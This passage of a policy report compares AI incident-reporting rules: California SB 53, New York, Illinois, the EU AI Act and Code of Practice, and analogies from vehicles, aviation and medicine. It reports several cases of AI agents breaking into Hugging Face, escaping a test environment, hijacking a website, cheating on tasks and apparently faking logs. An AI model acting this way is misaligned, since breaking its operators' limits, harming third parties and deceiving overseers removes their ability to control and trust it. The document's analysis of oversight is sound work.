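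At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told lawmakers that the breach "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, he did not say which element was missing. A spokesperson for the office added only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office's conclusion is defensible on catastrophic risk, but it became harder to defend on deception about two weeks after the hearing, when the outside investigators published what they had found in the logs.

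Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents in May.

### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI also told the AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

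The case for reporting the incident under Article 3(49) alone is weak. Nobody died, critical infrastructure was not irreversibly disrupted, and the harm to property seems to have been modest. The strongest argument is based on fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data. If the models exposed people's data, someone may have infringed an obligation that protects that right. But KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken any customer data. The Code of Practice is a more direct basis for reporting, because the event was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI has signed the Code.

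Both routes could fail to cover a later incident. Companies do not have to sign the Code, and Meta refused to when it came out in July 2025. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. OpenAI attributed the breach to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A company testing only a pre-release model could argue that the Act did not apply to the test, even if the model harmed others.

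### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked how well rules of this kind detect real incidents. They drew up eight criteria based on the AI Act, SB 53 and reporting rules in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They then applied these criteria, rather than the statutes themselves, to ten documented incidents to see where the criteria failed. Finally, they changed facts in each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

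The criteria form a sequence of questions:

1. Did an AI system help to cause the event?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Did the event involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes straight to the highest level of response, even without harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
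5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth level on the scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

An incident's final class is *escalate* if countries need to coordinate a response, *alert* if they should share information or offer support, and *discard* if no international response is needed.

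| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by state-backed hackers using Anthropic's Claude Code; mass production of sexualized deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
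| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India, in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting software; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on severe events with a clear beginning and an identifiable role for AI, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well on harm that builds up from many small events. No single deepfake or conversation was severe enough to escalate, and the assessors escalated the two cases only because the fourth criterion let them consider the events in each case together. Even then, neither case met the scale's description of level four in any single category of harm. The decision to escalate therefore rested on the assessors' judgment of the overall harm, and another team might have judged it differently.

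Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often such criteria would miss an incident. The team that designed the criteria also judged the results, whereas the two studies of the Annex 2 test for disease outbreaks used outside experts to set the standard. Gomez and colleagues do use the exercise to identify four features of current laws that cause incidents to go undetected: triggers that require confirmed harm, assessment of each incident on its own, thresholds that developers cannot measure, and rules for discrete events applied to continuous harm.

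### Harm or near miss

A rule that requires a report only after harm occurs is easier to apply, since deaths and injuries are usually recorded. It also produces fewer reports. Its main weakness is that the developer often sees the dangerous event but never the harm. If a model helps a user design a weapon, the developer may have the conversation in its logs, but the police, who may later see the result, have no reason to connect it with a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues would require a report before any harm when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. The rule that states must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox follows the same reasoning.

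Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require a company to know too much before it reports. The government would often need a report to find out whether an incident involved deception or shows increased risk to the public. They would instead require reports based on how much an event is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures would all qualify.

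METR has found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to Arnold and Llerena. A near-miss trigger that covered every such attempt would produce the flood of reports that the Frontier Model Forum fears, so the trigger has to be limited to the attempts that matter.

OpenAI proposed one such trigger in August 2026, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to conduct by a model that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The word "could" means that no harm has to occur. The "control incident" in the US agencies' October guidance is broader because it includes a model compromising its operator's limits without affecting a third party. On a plain reading, the definitions classify four events differently.

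| Event | State laws | OpenAI's proposal | US agencies' "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| A pre-release OpenAI model leaves its test environment and posts on the website GitHub | Unlikely | No | Yes |
| An Anthropic model files visa applications on a live government site | No | No | Probably |
| Outsiders steal a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | No |

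OpenAI's wording closely fits its own best-known incident and covers little else. It would bring in few reports, but it would have missed the GitHub case. That case was an earlier sign of the same problem as the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI disclosed it only a day before admitting responsibility for the breach. Even the broadest definition in the table leaves out the theft of weights by people, because it covers only what an AI system does. A separate item for weights, like the one in the EU's Code, would close that gap. Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even without harm.

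### Lists, tests and numbers

A list of reportable events lets a company decide quickly whether to report, but it covers only what its drafters foresaw. Annex 2 of the health regulations combines a short list with a general test for everything else, and Gomez and colleagues similarly put three listed events ahead of their other criteria. The three state laws have only a list, and it is unclear in places because none of them defines "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

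The EU's general test is hard for developers to apply. To apply the part about fundamental rights, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation in EU law, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of an infringement in its own data. The part about "serious harm" to health is not much easier, because developers have no agreed measure of seriousness.

Numerical thresholds are easier to check but can leave large gaps. Gomez and colleagues imagine a cyber breach that affects 10,000 people and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall far below the state laws' thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. They prefer the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to report serious computer failures. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects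 in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000. A firm can check most of these within a day, and an incident that is small on one measure can still be large on another.

No list of reportable incidents will stay complete, so it matters who can change it. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. New York and Illinois must also publish annual reports, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively, that include any recommended changes to the law as a whole.

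### Single events or clusters

The state laws define catastrophic risk by what can happen in "a single incident". Suppose 10,000 copies of one model, working for different customers, each steal $200,000 from a different small company. The losses total $2 billion, but no theft comes near the threshold. None of the laws specifies whether this is one incident or 10,000. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to add together incidents with the same root cause.

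At the peak of the Grok case, users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues would rate a single image at two or three on their severity scale, but all the images together at four or five.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, found the same weakness in the Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73, which assume that one system causes one event. The draft would not clearly have made the espionage campaign that used Claude reportable, because the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked innocent. Another example is fuel prices in Germany, which rose when sellers' pricing algorithms began to react to one another, without any agreement between the sellers. A wider idea of causation would not be enough to make that price rise reportable, because higher fuel prices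 are hard to fit into any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) and each seller would know only about its own algorithm.

Some harms are continuous, so they can't be counted as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this counted as an incident, a company would have to report it indefinitely, but if it didn't, the law would not cover these people. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banking, where firms expect a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. An AI company would report a known harm when its rate rose unusually.

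If the normal rate is 70 users in every 100,000 and a regulator sets the limit at 90, a company would have to report a week at 95 but not a week at 75. User growth alone would not trigger a report, whereas it would if the limit were a simple count. But companies would first have to agree on what to measure and then measure it continuously. At present they publish occasional studies with different definitions. Basing the limit on the current rate also implies that this rate is acceptable, which nobody has decided.

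### Models inside the company

The state definitions do not exclude models that a company uses only internally, and companies must state in a report whether the incident involved internal use. The definitions may not cover models still in training, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a model partway through training may not have reached that number. OpenAI's proposal would explicitly extend the law to models in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

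Arnold and Llerena give the main reason to include unreleased models, which is that developers use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face breach happened during this kind of use. The argument against including them is that developers test models to provoke bad behaviour, so a duty to report whatever they find would give them a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena accept that this danger is real. They suggest requiring a minimum standard of testing, so that a company cannot avoid reports by not testing, and allowing companies to combine and anonymize some reports.

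OpenAI made its request on 21 August 2026, in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it might be too late to pass that year. Governor Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills that reached him, according to The National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026). Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, bear on AI safety and concern independent audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither covers what developers must report, and there is no sign so far that the legislature has changed SB 53's definition.

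### How high to set the bar

Supporters of a high reporting threshold have three reasonable arguments. A small agency can read only a limited number of reports. Writing a report takes staff away from containing the incident. And companies can follow a rule about deaths and injuries more reliably than one about worrying behaviour. The Office of Emergency Services made a version of the first argument when it defended SB 53 after the breach.

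Reporting more events would be less of a burden than it seems, because the state laws require only four things in a report: the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena conclude that a requirement this light can cover far more events, and that legislators should save the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. A company could send a brief notice for a wide range of events and a full account only for the worst, or when officials ask for one. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. This would address much of the concern about staff time. Officials would still have as many reports to read, though a notice with four items is quick to sort.

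A very high bar also makes silence hard to interpret. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If a year passes without a report, officials cannot tell whether companies had nothing to report, judged that their incidents fell below the bar, or ignored the law. With a lower bar, officials would expect a steady flow of minor reports, and a company that sent none would stand out.

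Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after eight members of Congress from California had called the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

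## Who must report, to whom, and how fast

Laws differ on who has to report an incident. The EU's rules for high-risk systems put the duty on the company that made the system, the American state laws put it on the company that trained the model, and cybersecurity laws usually put it on the organization that was attacked. The deadline for a first report ranges from one hour to 15 days.

### High-risk systems in the EU

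Suppose an ambulance service uses AI software to rank emergency calls by urgency, which the AI Act counts as a high-risk use. The software ranks a cardiac arrest as minor, and the caller dies. Under the Act, the company that makes the software is the *provider*, and the ambulance service is the *deployer*.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a causal link. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a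 breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

Deployers, such as the ambulance service, also have a duty to inform the provider immediately, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its obligations pass to the deployer.

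Article 73 starts the period when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. One paragraph of the draft guidance counts from when the provider becomes aware, but another counts from when either party does. If the ambulance service discovers the error on 1 March and tells the provider on 2 March, the report is due by 11 March if the service's awareness starts the period and by 12 March if only the provider's does. A day matters little in that case, but it matters more when a power grid fails, because the report is then due within two days.

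The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue this guidance. The Commission published the draft on 26 September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft. Parts of it are unfinished. For example, a list of situations in which a provider counts as unreachable stops after the first item. Spain's AI agency has meanwhile published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*.

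The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also notify the Commission immediately, even if it takes no action.

### General-purpose models under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", with no number of days. The numbers come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, so they bind only the companies that signed it. A signatory sends its first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within:

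- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The period for reporting starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

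The first report must give the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the company's response, and any action the company recommends that the authorities take. The company can leave two harder items until later: an analysis of the root cause (including the inputs that led to the model's harmful outputs and any safeguards that failed) and any related pattern it has found while monitoring the model (including data on near misses). The company must record what it does not yet know.

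If a developer learns on 1 March that its model has broken into another company's systems, its first report is due by 6 March. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, which means by 3 April and 1 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 May, the final report is due within 60 days, by 9 July.

The company largely decides when that last period starts. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the wider risk. The company must keep sending updates until it declares the incident resolved, but the earlier it does so, the sooner its full explanation is due.

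The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Since a single incident can produce several reports, act legal would have expected the form to include a field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the last. Without one, an official may mistake an update for a new incident. The Code allows a company to add similar incidents to the report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. This saves work but makes the number of reports a poor guide to the number of incidents.

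### The state deadlines

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, leaves the developer to work out which authority is appropriate.

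New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The Illinois provisions "closely mirror" New York's, according to a remark quoted in WAND's *AI regulation*, a local television report. New York legislators brought most of the RAISE Act into line with California's law but kept their shorter deadline, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

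The start of the period for reporting matters as much as its length. In a hypothetical case, a frontier model escapes its operator's control and attacks a hospital's network, and a patient dies as a result. On 1 March the developer's engineers find logs that make the model's role likely, and on 8 March an internal inquiry confirms it.

| Law | Period starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 1 March, on reasonable belief | 4 March |
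| EU Code of Practice (cybersecurity breach) | 1 March, on awareness that the model was involved | 6 March |
| California, if the logs count as discovery | 1 March | 16 March |
| California, if only the inquiry does | 8 March | 23 March |

None of these laws sets a deadline for noticing an incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false police tip. If the tip had been reportable in California, the company would still have had another 15 days to report it. The International Health Regulations have the same gap.

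California gives companies 15 days to report, the longest deadline of the three laws, but requires the least information. A report is a short notice with four items. Fifteen days would make more sense if the law required the results of an investigation. The best argument for the longer deadline is that a company needs time to decide whether an event qualifies, especially if it must judge whether a model was deceptive. But from 1 January 2027, a company subject to all three laws will have to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway, and could then send California the same text.

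Under the California and Illinois laws, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. Neither law requires an update or a final report, so officials may receive only the first notice.

Large frontier developers (more than $500 million in annual revenue) must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a public portal through which anyone else may report an incident. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

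### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws require only frontier developers to report, although other organizations also run frontier models and sometimes see them misbehave first. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) cite these cases in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* as a sign that such incidents now surface during testing. The state laws would not require a tester that saw a critical safety incident to report it, and the developer might never learn of it. The EU's Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to tell users, and companies that build on their models, how to report incidents.

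It is also unclear who must report incidents involving modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a May version of the bill, does not hold the original developer responsible for a version that an unaffiliated person has modified. The person who modified it becomes the frontier developer if they meet the definition, which depends on whether the computing power of the original training run counts towards their total. If it does, a student who adjusts a downloaded frontier model on one machine could have 72 hours to report an incident, but otherwise nobody has to report it.

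Companies may also lack a procedure for deciding who on staff should file. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no information about frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI described internal plans for responding to incidents.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The longest-running US federal reporting duty specific to automated systems applies to cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to more than 100 manufacturers and operators. California's rule for companies testing self-driving cars dates from 2014 and gives them ten days to report a collision.

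The federal order covered two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system* does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A *Level 2 driver-assistance system* steers and controls speed while a human driver remains responsible. The order applied if either kind was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

The order originally gave a company one day after learning of a serious crash to report it. A crash was serious if it killed someone or sent them to hospital, if a vehicle needed towing, if an air bag opened, or if it involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The company had to file an updated report on the tenth day. For automated driving systems, companies also had to report less serious crashes once a month, or file a statement that they had none to report. NHTSA has since changed several of these rules.

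This design avoids several weaknesses of the newer AI laws. A company had to decide only whether the technology had been switched on, not whether it had caused the crash. The reporting period started when the company received notice from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, so a company could not gain time by postponing its own inquiry. The monthly statements distinguished companies that had no crashes from those that had ignored the order.

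The order relied on events that are easy to see, such as an air bag opening. Chatbots and AI agents produce few signs as clear as that. The order also produced duplicate reports, because a car's manufacturer, software developer and fleet operator could each have to report the same crash. Anyone counting crashes in NHTSA's data has to match these reports first.

### China and other countries

China has the shortest deadlines, in rules that cover cybersecurity incidents rather than AI specifically. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to all network operators when an incident passes a severity threshold. Operators of critical information infrastructure must report within one hour, and most other operators must report to the regulator's provincial office within four. An operator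 that cannot yet judge the cause or impact may send the basic facts first and the rest later. Operators must send a full analysis within 30 days of finishing their response.

These rules would cover a break-in by an AI agent because of its effect on the network. China's rules on AI itself set no such deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to remove unlawful content, correct their models and report to the authorities. Separate rules on synthetic media require "timely" reports. Both sets of rules mainly concern content that the government forbids.

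Few other countries have rules for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on incident reporting in force in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of all the provisions they mapped, on reporting and three other subjects, were in binding law. Most countries route reports through channels built for other purposes, so the duty falls on companies that use AI, such as platforms and supervised firms, rather than those that train models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

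In the United States, Congressman Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report serious incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders, who could learn of an incident nine days after the developer did. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would require reports similar to those in the California and New York laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

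| Rule | Who reports | To whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatory developers of the most capable models | AI Office; national authorities where applicable | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to another authority if danger is imminent |
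| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours to another authority if danger is imminent |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers of the most capable models | Department of Commerce | 7 days |
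| US crash-reporting order (2021 version) | Vehicle manufacturers and operators | NHTSA | 1 day if serious; otherwise monthly |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Network operators | Cybersecurity authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

### Speed and completeness

A company that reports within three days will often not know why its model acted as it did. In the Hugging Face case, outside investigators published their evidence of faked logs about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, too late for even a 15-day report to include it.

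Under staged reporting, a company first reports what it already knows about an incident and later reports what it has to find out. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Requiring a complete account at once would push companies to guess, or to delay admitting they had discovered an incident. If companies had to send only a brief notice, officials might never learn the cause.

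Among the laws written for AI, only the EU's Code sets deadlines for every stage of reporting. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report and requires a complete one later, but sets no deadline for the second. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that does not know after two days whether damage to infrastructure is irreversible should report anyway and settle the question later. A similar rule in the state laws would let a developer report a suspected deception before proving it.

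Staged reporting requires engineers to write updates while they are still repairing the damage, and officials to act on facts that may change. Article 73 gives the market surveillance authority seven days to take measures after receiving the notification, whether or not the report is complete. A fast but thin report could therefore leave officials choosing measures before the provider has found the cause.

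Article 73 also gives providers a practical reason to report early. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the incident's causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates and edits to log files. A company that wants to repair a dangerous fault quickly should therefore contact the authority first.

### One event, several reports

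To limit double reporting, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of many high-risk systems to report only infringements of fundamental rights if they have an equivalent reporting duty elsewhere in EU law. The same applies to medical devices. The draft applies this to NIS2, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive on essential services, and DORA, the EU's financial resilience law. If an AI system that manages electricity supply fails and blacks out a city, the energy and cybersecurity authorities handle the case. If the system uses a proxy for household income to choose which districts lose power, and so cuts off poor areas more often, the provider must also report it under the AI Act.

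This exemption leaves little for the Act's shortest deadline to cover. Providers have to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but the draft exempts providers of systems that manage water, gas, electricity and road traffic from this duty. The Act exempts only providers that have equivalent reporting duties. A software company that sells to a grid operator may have no such duties, so under the draft's wider reading, possibly nobody would have to tell an authority what went wrong inside the software.

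DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) warns that operators in energy, transport, health and finance may have to send separate notices to several authorities at once. Makers of machinery, lifts and toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the law for their product, and the Commission has put off explaining how these duties fit together. Cars, aircraft and ships are outside Article 73 because they have their own rules.

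American states have planned for a federal reporting law but not for overlap between their own laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard becomes a breach of state law. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that chose it. The May version of the Illinois bill adds the condition that the federal rule must also require independent audits.

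Under both California's law and that version of the Illinois bill, a developer must report even if it has already reported to another state. More states may also require reports, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws. A shared form would remove most of the extra work, because California and Illinois require nearly the same few facts.

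Two reports on the same incident can contain different information. After the July breach, Hugging Face knew what had happened to its computers, and OpenAI could find out why. Cybersecurity laws require a report from the victim, while frontier-AI laws require one from the developer, usually to a different agency. Officials need both reports to understand the incident fully, and a way to tell that they describe the same incident.

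## Getting truthful reports: penalties, protection and investigation

A developer usually holds the best evidence about its own incident. It can report the event late, understate its severity, or not report it at all, and officials will often have no way to tell. Whether it reports truthfully depends largely on how much it would lose by doing so.

### What a company weighs before it reports

Victims can use a report to sue. Customers may leave, rivals may learn where the company's safeguards are weak, and engineers will spend weeks answering questions. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out. A company that considers only money will report when

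**cost of reporting < chance of exposure × cost of exposure**

Suppose a law requires developers to report any case of a model destroying a customer's data, and one company discovers a case. It expects a report to cost $20 million in claims and lost business. If a journalist exposes the incident later, the company will pay the same $20 million, another $10 million because customers no longer trust it, and a fine of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. The company puts the chance of exposure at 30%. Staying silent then costs an average of 0.3 × $31 million, or $9.3 million, less than half the cost of reporting.

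| Situation | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, 30% chance of exposure | $9.3 million | $20 million | Silence |
| Fine rises to $10 million | $12 million | $20 million | Silence |
| Chance of exposure rises to 70% | $21.7 million | $20 million | Reporting |
| Legal protection cuts the cost of reporting to $8 million | $9.3 million | $8 million | Reporting |

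If nothing else changed, the fine would have to reach about $37 million before reporting became cheaper than staying silent. European fines can go that high. A developer of general-purpose models that breaks the AI Act faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the limit is $300 million, which would be enough to make silence the worse choice, provided the company believed that the Commission would come anywhere near the maximum.

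Heavy fines for failing to report incidents also give a company a reason to monitor its models less closely, since it cannot report incidents it has not detected.

### Evidence from medicine and aviation

Doctors risk little by reporting a drug's side effect, but they seldom do it. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries, each comparing the reactions researchers found through intensive searches with those reported to the official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported to it. The median was only slightly lower, at 85%, in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

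Fear of punishment cannot explain most of that gap. To report a drug reaction, a doctor has to suspect the drug, even though the illness itself might explain the symptom, and then find time to fill in a form. Airlines report most collisions with wildlife because a bird strike is hard to mistake for anything else. Harm from a chatbot or an AI agent is often hard to trace to its cause, as a drug reaction is, so many incidents would go unreported even without penalties.

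Where people do fear punishment, protection can make a large difference to reporting. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about altitude. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline's warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

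NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they share a report. The FAA waives the penalty for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and filed a report within ten days, unless the event was a crime or an accident or the pilot had broken the rules in the previous five years. Reports have risen from about 4,800 a year in the early years to roughly 100,000 a year. Electronic forms and heavier air traffic explain some of the increase. The FAA has also added its own reporting channels, and Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

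A 2001 Danish law requires pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff to report safety events, and protects those who do so within 72 hours from prosecution and discipline. Failing to report is an offence, as is revealing who reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines and regulators, describes the result at Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, and Naviair received 980 reports of all kinds in the first year.

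The total of 980 reports exaggerates the effect of the legal protection, because Denmark also introduced a new reporting system and encouraged staff to report minor events. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which roughly tripled, are a fairer comparison, since controllers had a clear standard for them before and after the change. The Danish law made reporting less risky and also made failure to report punishable.

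### Penalties, secrecy and whistleblowers in AI law

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to HITRUST's *Understanding California's SB 53 Law for AI Governance and Compliance*. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and only from *large* frontier developers, a category based on revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law if they don't. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large. If so, only one company could have been fined at that time. New York will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

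Companies have less to lose by reporting incidents when the reports are kept confidential. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, so journalists and rivals cannot obtain them through a records request. The AI Act requires authorities to protect companies' trade secrets. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have also agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute found few details about how this works in practice.

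Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has complied. The yearly summary that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish will not solve this, because it leaves out names. So few companies are covered that readers may be able to guess the names anyway, which would weaken the protection that secrecy offers.

Employees who speak up make it more likely that an unreported incident will be exposed. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or managers who can act on it, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers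 must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

California's SB 53 protects people who report the worst dangers, but many useful warnings concern smaller ones. An OpenAI engineer who noticed in May that the company's agents were posting on a stranger's website would have struggled to qualify for that protection, since the state later decided that even the Hugging Face breach was not reportable. Other Californian laws protect workers who report a breach of any law, but most of the AI misbehaviour of 2026 broke no rule that a worker could easily name.

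Officials must also be able to judge what a whistleblower tells them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert for this purpose, and cites research that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and former employees.

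### Safe harbours

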